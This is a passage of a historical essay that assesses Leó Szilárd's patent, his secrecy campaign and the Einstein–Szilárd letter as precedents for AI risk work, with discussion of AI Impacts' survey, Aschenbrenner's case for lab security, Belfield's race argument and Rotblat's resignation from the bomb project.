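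AI Impacts carried over most of its other judgements from the patent to the campaign and the letter, on the ground that the problem was the same. That is doubtful for two criteria, feedback and scientific concern, because both had increased since the patent. By the spring of 1939 physicists could count the neutrons that uranium released, so Szilárd could get quick feedback on whether the danger was real. The physicists Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf had also joined him in urging colleagues not to publish.

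With that correction, the patent is the effort that most resembles AI safety work as the critics describe it, and it achieved nothing. The campaign resembled that work less and achieved more, at a time when physicists already had a discovery to respond to. Three actions by one man cannot establish a trend, but they fit the pattern that Muehlhauser's version of the objection would predict.

AI Impacts applied the same test to H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes a world with atomic weapons, and called it "a moderately good example". Wells was early, and most scientists did not share his concern. The main problem was specificity, because people write novels for many reasons and Wells may not have been trying to reduce the danger.

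### The 2020 survey

One reasonably good example does not show whether there are others. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), written mainly by Rick Korzekwa, reports a search that took ten to twenty hours. It involved looking online, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty for promising leads. Korzekwa then spent about thirty minutes on each of twenty cases and rated them himself from 0 to 10 on each criterion. He also rated Szilárd and Asilomar for comparison.

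He used Berger's criteria with a few changes. He added severity, meaning how serious the threat was for the world, and replaced the fifteen-year threshold with a score that rises with the number of years. On every criterion, a higher score means a closer resemblance to AI risk work, so a 10 for feedback means there was hardly any. He then took a weighted average, with weights of 20 for years in advance, 10 for feedback, 5 for complexity of prediction, 3 for novelty, and 2 each for severity, scientific concern and specificity. Timing alone accounts for 45 per cent of the total weight, and timing and feedback together for 68 per cent.

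| Case | What it was | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leó Szilárd | His actions against the nuclear danger, as one case | 7.24 |
| Antibiotic resistance | Alexander Fleming's warning of 1945 | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe | Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers | 6.80 |
| Nordic Gene Bank | A reserve store of seeds | 6.74 |
| Geomagnetic storms | Protection of power and electronics from solar weather | 6.74 |
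| Fukushima Daiichi | Preparation for disaster at a nuclear plant | 6.74 |
| Swiss Redoubt | Defences against a possible invasion | 6.60 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | An agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons | 6.14 |
| *The Population Bomb* | Paul Ehrlich's warnings about overpopulation | 5.99 |
| Asilomar conference | Precautions on recombinant DNA | 5.70 |
| Moscow–Washington hot line | A direct link for use in crises | 3.90 |
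| Clair Patterson | A campaign against leaded petrol | 3.74 |
| Missile gap | The US response to a supposed Soviet lead | 3.22 |

The table shows a selection of the cases. AI Impacts gives Asilomar 5.70 in its table but 5.6 in its text.

Korzekwa found no clear example of prescient action among the twenty, though he thought six might prove to be examples on further study. The others did not qualify. Some people had responded to a problem that already existed, as Patterson did with lead. Others had prepared for something that could happen at any moment but was unlikely in a given year, such as a hurricane striking New Orleans. In some cases the remedy was simple, as with the year 2000 computer problem, which programmers could fix without starting decades ahead.

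Twenty leads yielded no clear example, which suggests that few successes are known because people seldom make efforts of this kind, or because such efforts leave few traces. This somewhat weakens the pessimistic argument, which depends on a long record of failures, but it doesn't show that the efforts work.

### How much the ranking can bear

Szilárd's case scored 0.13 points above antibiotic resistance, but the ratings are far too uncertain to support that ranking. Korzekwa gave each case a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate, and on average the high estimate was 80 per cent larger than the low one. More than half the cases had high estimates above Szilárd's best guess.

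Fleming's second place also looks doubtful, for a different reason. Doctors were already reporting penicillin-resistant staphylococci in the 1940s, but AI Impacts writes that Fleming's warning came more than twenty years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria. A gap of about twenty years fits pneumococci, a different group of bacteria, but dating the threat from the first resistant infections would give Fleming a much lower score for timing.

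Szilárd's own score also depends heavily on a date. The survey treats his actions over several years as one case, and its text does not specify which year the rating assumes. If Korzekwa counted from the patent in 1934, eleven years before the bomb, a reader can use AI Impacts' published figures to calculate how the score would change if he had counted from the letter in 1939, six years before. AI Impacts does not make this calculation itself.

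The published timing scores are 2.75 for zero years, 7.1 for ten and 9.6 for twenty. Linear interpolation gives 5.36 for six years and 7.35 for eleven, a difference of 1.99 points. Timing has a weight of 20 out of 44, so using six years instead of eleven lowers the overall score by 1.99 × 20/44, or about 0.9, from 7.24 to roughly 6.3. Szilárd drops from first place to seventh, behind antibiotic resistance, Open Quantum Safe, the gene bank, geomagnetic storms, Fukushima and the Swiss Redoubt.

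AI Impacts says it used a curve, which it calls a root logistic function, instead of straight lines. The formula 10/√(1 + e^((10−t)/4)), where t is the number of years, reproduces all three published values. It gives 5.2 for six years and 7.5 for eleven. The fall is then slightly larger, at about 1.05 points, but Szilárd still comes seventh.

The date can also raise his score. The criterion measures how long before the *expected* arrival of the threat someone acted, and if Szilárd in 1934 expected the bomb fifteen years later, his score rises by about half a point. Nobody knows what he expected. His first place therefore depends on a judgement about his state of mind in 1934 and on the decision to treat the patent as representative of his whole career. Another of his ideas, the hot line, which he proposed to Khrushchev in 1960, is near the bottom of the same table. Korzekwa counted it among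 the four poorest examples because it responded to a danger everyone could already see.

A high score, such as Szilárd's 7.24, does not mean that an effort succeeded, or even that the danger was real. Ehrlich's predictions about overpopulation proved inaccurate, yet *The Population Bomb* scored above Asilomar because Ehrlich warned of something novel and severe without much help from scientists or feedback. Preparations for a religious apocalypse scored 4.88, higher than the 3.74 for Patterson, whose campaign helped to get lead out of petrol.

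### Feedback

The cases differed most from AI risk in the amount of feedback people had. The average score on that criterion was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Korzekwa had expected some efforts to have almost no feedback, but even those offered some way to learn. People who prepared for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, who planned for an invasion that never came, could see from other countries' wars which equipment and tactics worked.

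AI Impacts offers two interpretations. The first is that feedback may be abundant, so people working on AI should expect to get some even if they can't yet see where it will come from. Several cases support this view because they seemed to lack feedback at first but turned out to have it, sometimes to the surprise of the people involved. The second is that AI risk may be unusual. AI Impacts cites arguments, including one by Yudkowsky, that people will have to get the control of advanced AI right the first time. On this view, the past cases are reassuring only because they were easier.

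The survey cannot show which of them is right, because ordinary cases would show plenty of feedback either way. The answer depends on what kind of feedback people need. Szilárd's experiment of March 1939 gave him a good deal of evidence about whether the danger was real, but he had no experiment to test whether secrecy was slowing the Germans. Historical cases can therefore seem to have plenty of feedback even where the people involved were guessing whether their remedy worked.

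## The view that he shows dangerous results should be kept secret

Szilárd had a plan for scientific secrecy more than three years before anyone discovered fission. In 1935 he told a British professor that nuclear energy might bring an industrial revolution but could cause a disaster first, and that physicists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. Under the arrangement he described in a letter to Lindemann, researchers would share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to consider action premature until it was too late.

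In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Britain's leading physicists had little enthusiasm for the idea. They thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the reactions Szilárd then had in mind. They also suspected that he had taken out his secret patent to make money. Even those who felt most responsible for the uses of science disliked secrecy, because they relied on open criticism to correct mistakes.

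In 1939 and 1940, Szilárd tried again to keep research secret, this time with a real discovery to protect. Writers who want AI companies to guard their discoveries admire this effort, and credit him with getting scientists to keep a secret and thereby holding back Germany. The evidence that he got scientists to keep the secret is much better than the evidence that this held back Germany.

### Asking physicists to wait

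In January 1939, when news of fission reached New York, Szilárd turned first to Fermi, who dismissed the danger. Szilárd recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that if fission released neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible and might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He made no firm request, but said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. The French had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. Weeks went by without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot-Curie and Hans Halban, recalled, "We simply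 published." Their note in *Nature* in mid-March reported that fission releases neutrons.

Szilárd, Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University had found the same thing, and estimated about two neutrons per fission. German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. A few days later Szilárd and Teller pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi hated the idea but said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He then heard about the French note and decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He argued that if the Americans refused to publish, Joliot-Curie would have to join them, since they could read his results but he could not read theirs. They left the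 decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, who did not decide quickly.

Meanwhile Szilárd's friends widened the campaign. On 31 March Weisskopf cabled Halban with a proposal. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support. Niels Bohr, who ran the institute in Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that the secret could be kept, but he agreed to go along. A group in Washington also studying fission promised to withhold future papers, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. By early April only the French had not agreed.

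### Joliot-Curie's refusal

Joliot-Curie discussed the cable at length with his colleagues. He believed in the fellowship of scientists across borders and had little sympathy for secrecy. The team could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to such an unprecedented pact, proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

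They also wanted funding to develop nuclear power, and could lose it if they came second. On 1 and 2 May they filed patent applications for a nuclear reactor, which Wellerstein describes in *This Week in Nuclear History*. They prepared a third application, on bombs, at the same time. In 1942 Bush arranged for the US Patent Office to declare the reactor applications secret, which imposed on the team some of the secrecy it had refused.

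The French first replied, around 5 April, that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. This was a misunderstanding, since the neutrons the Washington group had found came from radioactive fragments some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilárd explained the difference and asked again. Joliot-Curie replied that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now, so the news report was probably not his main reason for refusing.

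The French also refused because they believed that nobody would build an atomic bomb for many years. They were right about the bomb physicists then imagined, which contained tons of natural uranium. But nobody had seriously considered separating enough uranium-235 for a weapon, or using plutonium, a heavier element that was still undiscovered.

Pegram concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print. On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Wellerstein, in his interview with Grace, gives the figure as 3.5, one more than the modern value of 2.5. The French paper made a chain reaction look much easier than it was. If four in ten of the neutrons from fission go on to split another nucleus, then with 3.5 neutrons per fission, k is 1.4 and the reaction grows quickly. With 2.5, k is exactly one, and with Columbia's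 estimate of two, it is 0.8 and the reaction dies out.

Officials soon heard about the French paper. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In its summary of Grace's study, MIRI blames the paper for several countries' nuclear weapons programmes. Weart says it set off official research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. His wording is better, because in 1939 these governments were only trying to find out what uranium could do.

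A longer silence would probably have gained months rather than years. Only the Paris and New York groups were doing this kind of experiment in March, so no third laboratory was about to publish. But physicists everywhere knew that uranium split and released neutrons, and a well-equipped laboratory could have counted them.

Szilárd's plan also needed everyone to agree. If each of ten laboratories has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In reality, the laboratories' choices affected one another, because a group that expects a rival to publish has a reason to publish first. Joliot-Curie's team thought in roughly this way, and their fear that Fermi would publish first was reasonable, since he had wanted to publish all along.

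### Censorship through the journals

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union carried on. Szilárd raised the problem with Lyman Briggs, chair of the Advisory Committee on Uranium. Szilárd pointed out that young physicists who stopped publishing also gave up their chance to build a reputation, and suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. The committee did nothing. When it met in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

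Szilárd had already begun to hold back results. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to make a reactor work and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. This was probably the paper he threatened to release that spring unless the government paid for his research. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

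In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilárd a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element capable of fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Szilárd replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publishing his.

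On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had carried out the first step of Turner's process without seeing any connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, whom Szilárd and Wigner had won over in long conversations. Breit chaired a small committee on uranium publications at the National Research Council and had begun writing to journal editors to ask for papers on fission before they were printed. His committee would pass harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a few readers. The sensitive papers would eventually be printed with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

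Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, and the government played no part in this. In December 1940 researchers at Berkeley discovered plutonium and sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*. The details did not appear in print until after the war, according to Jeremy Bernstein's *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

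Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, but he had advantages Szilárd had lacked. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Breit also had to persuade only a few editors in one country. Weart concludes that scientists can censor themselves when the danger is deadly enough, and that starting late may be far better than never. The Berkeley letter shows a weakness that Breit's system could reduce but not remove, which is that authors and editors have to recognise that a result is dangerous before they can withhold it.

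### The graphite measurement

The secret from 1940 that people cite most often is a measurement of carbon. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at thousands of kilometres per second. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, but uranium-238 tends to absorb neutrons before they slow down. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator between the lumps of uranium. A moderator is a material with light nuclei, and neutrons lose speed by bouncing off them.

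A good moderator must absorb very few neutrons. In carbon, a neutron bounces about a hundred times before it is slow enough, and a nucleus may absorb it at any of those collisions. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs hardly any, but it was extremely scarce in 1940. Graphite, a form of carbon, was available by the ton, but nobody knew whether it absorbed few enough neutrons to work.

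In April 1940, Anderson and Fermi used about four tons of graphite to measure the chance that carbon would absorb a neutron. Physicists express this chance as the size of a target, and the result was 3.0 millibarns, as Park, Herzele and Koeth report in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). The German theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a reactor could work only if the figure was no more than 7.8. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the result. Szilárd recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper" and thought the request absurd. But Pegram had second thoughts about openness and asked Fermi to keep the figure secret.

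In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite from Siemens and measured an absorption of 9.2. They burned some of it to see how much of the absorption came from impurities, and attributed 1.7 to the ash. That left 7.5 for the carbon, with a margin of error of one, too close to Höcker's limit. Bothe concluded that even the purest carbon was hardly usable. German physicists relied on heavy water from then on and never obtained enough. Weart wrote in 1976 that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Fermi's figure had appeared in print.

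### How much the silence mattered

Park and colleagues reject the idea that Bothe's mistake cost Germany a graphite reactor. Both sides inferred absorption from the average distance, L, that neutrons diffused through the graphite. The formula is

σₐ = 1/(3N²σₛL²)

where σₐ measures absorption, N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Bothe used 4 barns for σₛ and Fermi 4.1, but the modern figure is 4.93. Since σₐ falls as σₛ rises, their figures for graphite came out about a fifth too high. This correction lowers Bothe's result for the Siemens graphite from 9.2 to 7.7.

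Even the corrected figure is poor, because the graphite really was impure. It contained about seven atoms of boron per million, enough to add roughly 4.3 millibarns to the 3.15 of pure carbon. Bothe missed the boron because much of it escapes when graphite burns, so it was not in the ash. Fermi's group ran into the same puzzle that month. Szilárd guessed that boron was being lost in the burning, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had measured the boron in the graphite for him, replied that any such loss would be small. Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 was nearly right for pure carbon, but partly by accident. He had measured commercial graphite, which should have given a higher number, and errors in his method probably hid the difference.

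Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported the boron impurity in April 1941. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but still ruled out carbon because it thought making purer graphite was practically impossible. The Americans had better raw material. That winter they learned of an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and the US government then gave nuclear graphite the highest wartime priority. Siemens had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and Germany was short of coke even for steel.

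These findings considerably weaken the story that a secret defeated Germany. Ord's chart of the steps towards a plutonium bomb lists understanding graphite and acquiring it as separate steps. Fermi's figure would have helped German physicists understand graphite, but it would not have helped them get the coke they needed to acquire it.

The story's defenders can still argue that a published figure from Fermi might have led the Germans to look for cleaner graphite almost a year earlier, since they had reason to blame the carbon itself until Hanle's report. After the war, a Siemens manager told Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that the manager meant graphite purified by heat, which removes most metals but leaves the boron.

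Szilárd knew none of this when he asked Fermi to keep his result secret. Secrecy would delay one publication and might deny Germany a reactor, so the request was sensible even if it turned out to change little. Grace judged Szilárd's efforts as a whole in much the same way. But admirers of the secrecy rarely consider that Fermi's result, if published, could have corrected the British as well as the Germans. According to Weart, the French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

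### The lesson AI writers draw

Yudkowsky and Soares praise Szilárd mainly for confronting Fermi. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, they write that Fermi wanted to publish the idea of a chain reaction where Germany could read it, and that he fortunately lost the argument. They credit Fermi with changing his behaviour before he could see the technology himself. They argue that people have avoided some awful events because somebody forced such a conversation.

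Weart's history partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Talking to people won over Breit and got a reluctant Fermi to delay his first papers. But those papers came out a few weeks later, because Joliot-Curie had refused to hold back his own results. Szilárd had sent him one tentative letter and then cables, when a personal visit or a word from Fermi might have done more. Yudkowsky and Soares leave Joliot-Curie out, so their readers do not learn that secrecy failed even after Szilárd had persuaded his colleagues in New York.

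In *Lock down the labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will decide military competition between the United States and China, and that American companies protect their work on it about as well as an ordinary start-up protects its software. He worries that thieves could copy the file containing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. He also worries about the theft of what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries behind such systems, which he thinks could be worth as much as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power. He wants data centres with no connection to outside networks, strict vetting of staff and, eventually, the government's help.

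Aschenbrenner uses Szilárd as a precedent for keeping dangerous results secret. He writes that most physicists rebuffed Szilárd, that secrecy came "just in time", and that the missing graphite figure put Germany on a wrong path that doomed its bomb project. Each of these claims needs correcting. By April 1939 British, Danish and American physicists had agreed to cooperate, and the French were the exception. Secrecy came too late to hide the number of neutrons released in fission. Aschenbrenner also dates the graphite measurement to the autumn of 1940, but Weart puts it in the spring, as do Park and colleagues, and he describes graphite as a moderator for a bomb, but it was used in a reactor. Most importantly, he presents the missing figure as decisive, where Weart wrote only "might conceivably", and later work on German graphite makes the stronger claim hard to believe.

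Aschenbrenner's argument about AI can still hold despite these corrections, because it depends mostly on the threat of espionage. Critics say that strict security would slow American companies down. He accepts that a single company might lose out to competitors if security slowed it by ten per cent. But he thinks the country would be better off working at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping a lead than working at full speed and losing it because rivals stole everything. Others say that the United States would stay ahead even after a leak. He replies that the size of the lead matters, because one or two years would be enough time to make the technology safe, but one or two months would not.

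During the war, Breit's committee could hide results from people who read the *Physical Review*, but the Manhattan Project lost its secrets to Soviet agents despite its guards and military security. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, credits this espionage for how quickly the Soviet Union built its own bomb, by 1949. This is a reason to doubt that the secrecy Aschenbrenner wants would hold, since the Manhattan Project already had much of what he proposes. He could fairly answer that it is also a reason for tighter security.

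Withholding papers can also reveal that there is a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### Secrecy that outlived its purpose

Wellerstein considers the self-censorship campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, ahead of the patent and the letter to Roosevelt. He told Grace that it got physicists to think concretely about security and led to the first serious system for reviewing their papers before publication. Between 1939 and 1943, control of this system passed gradually to civilian government agencies and then to the army. The scientists who began it thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

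Szilárd is hardly to blame for decisions governments made after 1945, and Weart notes that he later argued strongly for open publication. But people who start a system of secrecy may not get to decide when it ends. By September 1945 Bush, who had done more than anyone to build the wartime system, was warning President Truman that the United States could not keep scientific knowledge from the Russians without also keeping it from most American scientists.

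Belfield thinks secrecy can also mislead the people who work under it. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay addressed to people who work on AI risk, he describes Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project who learned in the autumn of 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme. Rotblat resigned, but he did not tell his colleagues why because he was threatened with deportation. Belfield's other example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts believed that the Soviet Union was building hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, compared with about forty American ones. The government classified the estimate above top secret, which he thinks helped the false belief persist.

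Belfield accepts that some secrecy is justified, for example to keep dangerous knowledge from an opponent. Szilárd wanted to withhold results that would help Germany build a bomb, which is different from hiding evidence that Germany was not building one. Secrecy may not explain why only Rotblat left. A reader of the essay pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had access to the same information and stayed.

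The two kinds of secrecy are hard to separate in practice, because scientists who hide their results also hide how little progress they have made. Belfield suggests that a sudden stop in publishing may be a sign that a rival has begun a crash programme. German physicists stopped publishing on fission in September 1939, which would have looked like such a sign, although Germany never attempted anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

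## The view that his alarm helped start a race against no one

The harshest judgement on Szilárd in AI risk writing starts from the fact that Germany never attempted its own Manhattan Project. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield calls the Einstein–Szilárd letter a tragedy. He admires the scientists who wanted the bomb and calls them heroes, but he thinks they were racing hard against an opponent that had dropped out, and that the world got nuclear weapons sooner as a result.

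### The argument step by step

Belfield tells his essay as a pair of stories. The story about Szilárd contains an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The scientists who pressed for an American bomb did so because they feared that Hitler would get one first.
2. Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious one during the war.
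3. The United States would not have made an all-out effort if leading scientists had not called for it and joined it.
4. The main effect of their work was therefore to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade.

Belfield uses "sprint" to mean an all-out effort with very large funding, such as a project that spends at least 0.4 per cent of a country's GDP in its peak year. US GDP was roughly $220 billion in 1944, so 0.4 per cent was about $900 million. The Apollo programme qualifies as a sprint. Germany researched uranium throughout the war but never came near this level of spending, so its project was not a sprint by Belfield's definition.

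The fear of a German bomb is the best-supported premise. German chemists had discovered fission, and few people in 1939 had reason to think that German physicists would fall behind. But by January 1944 Szilárd had a motive besides fear of Germany. He told Vannevar Bush that politicians would probably not control uranium until the bomb's use had demonstrated its power.

Belfield gives three reasons for the German decision. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war. Raw materials and workers were scarce, and the arms industry needed them elsewhere. Heisenberg also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The estimate of three to four years looks sensible in hindsight. The United States, with far greater resources, tested its first bomb in July 1945, three years and one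 month after the German decision, and Germany had surrendered by then.

The word "decision" may suggest more deliberation than there was. Speer recalled in his memoirs that the records of his conferences with Hitler mention nuclear fission only once, and very briefly. It seems that Germany declined to spend heavily on a bomb and that Hitler gave the matter little thought. This hardly affects Belfield's argument, which depends only on Germany not having sprinted for a bomb.

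The claim about the scientists' influence is harder to establish. When a reader asked what the United States would have done without that influence, Belfield answered that it would have acted like the other major powers. By his account, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all saw that a bomb would cost a huge amount and probably arrive too late. But those countries were under bombardment, blockade or invasion for much of the war, while the United States was richer and safer, with industry to spare, so their restraint is weak evidence of what it would have chosen. The claim also concerns scientists in general, so it could be true even if Szilárd's letter made little difference.

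Belfield thinks the bomb came perhaps a decade early. He argues that a peacetime government would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 per cent of GDP on an unproven weapon, and that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because its spies had penetrated the American project. He speculates that a delay might have led to a milder arms race. Early proposals for international control of nuclear weapons failed partly because of Stalin's distrust, and Stalin died on 5 March 1953. A bomb that arrived in the mid-1950s would also have entered a world that did not believe such weapons had ended a war.

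These reasons support some delay, but not specifically ten years. The length matters because the hope about Stalin depends on a delay of more than seven and a half years. A delay of five years would have put the first test in July 1950, a month after the Korean War began, which would have been a dangerous time to introduce a weapon that no government had yet learned to handle.

### Why he wrote it for people who work on AI

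Belfield's second story concerns Daniel Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear strategy in the late 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Ellsberg believed in the missile gap and feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. He worked seventy-hour weeks and did not join RAND's pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. Khrushchev's boast of turning out missiles "like sausages" was a bluff. Belfield thinks the false alarm brought about large missile forces around five years earlier than would otherwise have happened. He quotes Ellsberg on the urgency, the late nights and the feeling of knowing something the public did not, then asks readers who work on AI risk whether any of it sounds familiar.

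Because of this resemblance, he fears that in the next few decades well-meaning AI researchers and policy experts will come to believe in an "AGI gap", a better than ten per cent chance that a reckless or hostile rival will build AGI first, and will then call for a sprint of their own. By the GDP figures he used in 2022, a sprint would cost the United States about $84 billion a year. He thinks the most likely version is an American project that people justify by pointing to China. If China were not sprinting, the Americans would have rushed towards a dangerous technology for no reason, with its safety problems unsolved.

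Part of this happened quickly. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued that the United States must keep its lead over China. That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Belfield was right to expect the argument, though neither event shows that a sprint against China would be a mistake, which depends on what China is doing.

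His first advice is to check that the race is real. Governments and researchers could track where computing power goes, what rival states spend and where the best scientists work, using both spies and public sources. His other main advice is that scientists should not give up their power too easily, since a government cannot race without them. He cites a survey in which AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, and says their reluctance has slowed the United States in that field.

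Rohin, a reader, found the advice about power puzzling, because the atomic scientists seemed to have used their power very effectively to act on a mistaken belief. Belfield replied that scientists can refuse to join the calls for a sprint, and can leave once they learn that there is no race. He gave the hydrogen bomb as an example. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Fermi and other senior physicists strongly opposed building it, but the government overruled them and, in Belfield's telling, they kept taking part.

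### Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to quit the bomb project on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science. A few others, including Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, refused to join it at all. Rotblat told his story in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints the second half as *Rotblat Account*. He gave the historian Martin Sherwin more details in 1989, in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*.

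The Polish physicist Rotblat saw early in 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible, and he tried to put the thought aside. That year he moved to Liverpool to work with Chadwick. As his fear of Germany grew, he justified the research by reasoning that if Britain also had a bomb, it could deter Hitler from using his by threatening to retaliate. Rotblat never intended anyone to drop it. He later thought this reasoning foolish, because a defeated Hitler would probably have destroyed London whatever happened to Germany afterwards.

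In August 1939 Rotblat took his calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein. Wertenstein found no mistake and refused to tell him what to do, but said he himself would not work on such a thing. Rotblat returned to Liverpool a few days before Germany invaded Poland, leaving his wife, Tola, behind. Poland's quick defeat ended his hesitation, and he asked Chadwick to let him begin.

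Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and stayed at first with the Chadwicks. One evening in March, Groves came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt the remark betrayed an ally. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on Rotblat's special radio, and sometimes stayed to discuss the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West.

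Rotblat also reasoned that if the American project was taking this long with such enormous resources, Germany was unlikely to finish first. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans might "find a shortcut", a phrase of his quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. He decided to leave after Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, Germany was not working on a bomb.

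Rotblat's accounts of that news differ in detail. He told Sherwin firmly that it came in October 1944. Shortly before his death in 2005, he exchanged e-mails with a contributor to The New York Review of Books, who reported that the evidence came from Alsos, an American mission that followed the Allied armies to learn how far the German project had got. Alsos found its main evidence in Strasbourg, which the Allies did not capture until late November. Either the October date is wrong or Chadwick had an earlier source. In both versions, Rotblat resigned because his reason for being there had gone.

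When Chadwick passed on the request, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. The only true part was that Rotblat had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe who was in distress, which broke a security rule even though Chadwick had approved the visits. The agents who followed Rotblat had invented conversations and dated them, and he could show that some of those meetings had never happened.

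The intelligence chief admitted the file was worthless, but he insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Belfield, following Ellsberg, writes that officials threatened to deport Rotblat, and the New York Review contributor writes that they threatened to arrest him. Rotblat's own essay mentions neither threat. He and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife, which was true. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of all his research notes and letters had disappeared on the way from Washington to New York, and nobody ever found it.

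Joseph Rotblat's wife, Tola, did not survive the war. According to CERN Courier, Rotblat resolved after the bombing of Japan to campaign against nuclear weapons and to turn from nuclear physics to medicine. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat could not discuss his decision at the time, but he learned his colleagues' reasons for staying from earlier and much later conversations. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could begin after the test. Some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Others thought the project ought to stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that all of these scientists were the minority with a social conscience, and that most were content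 to let someone else decide how their work was used.

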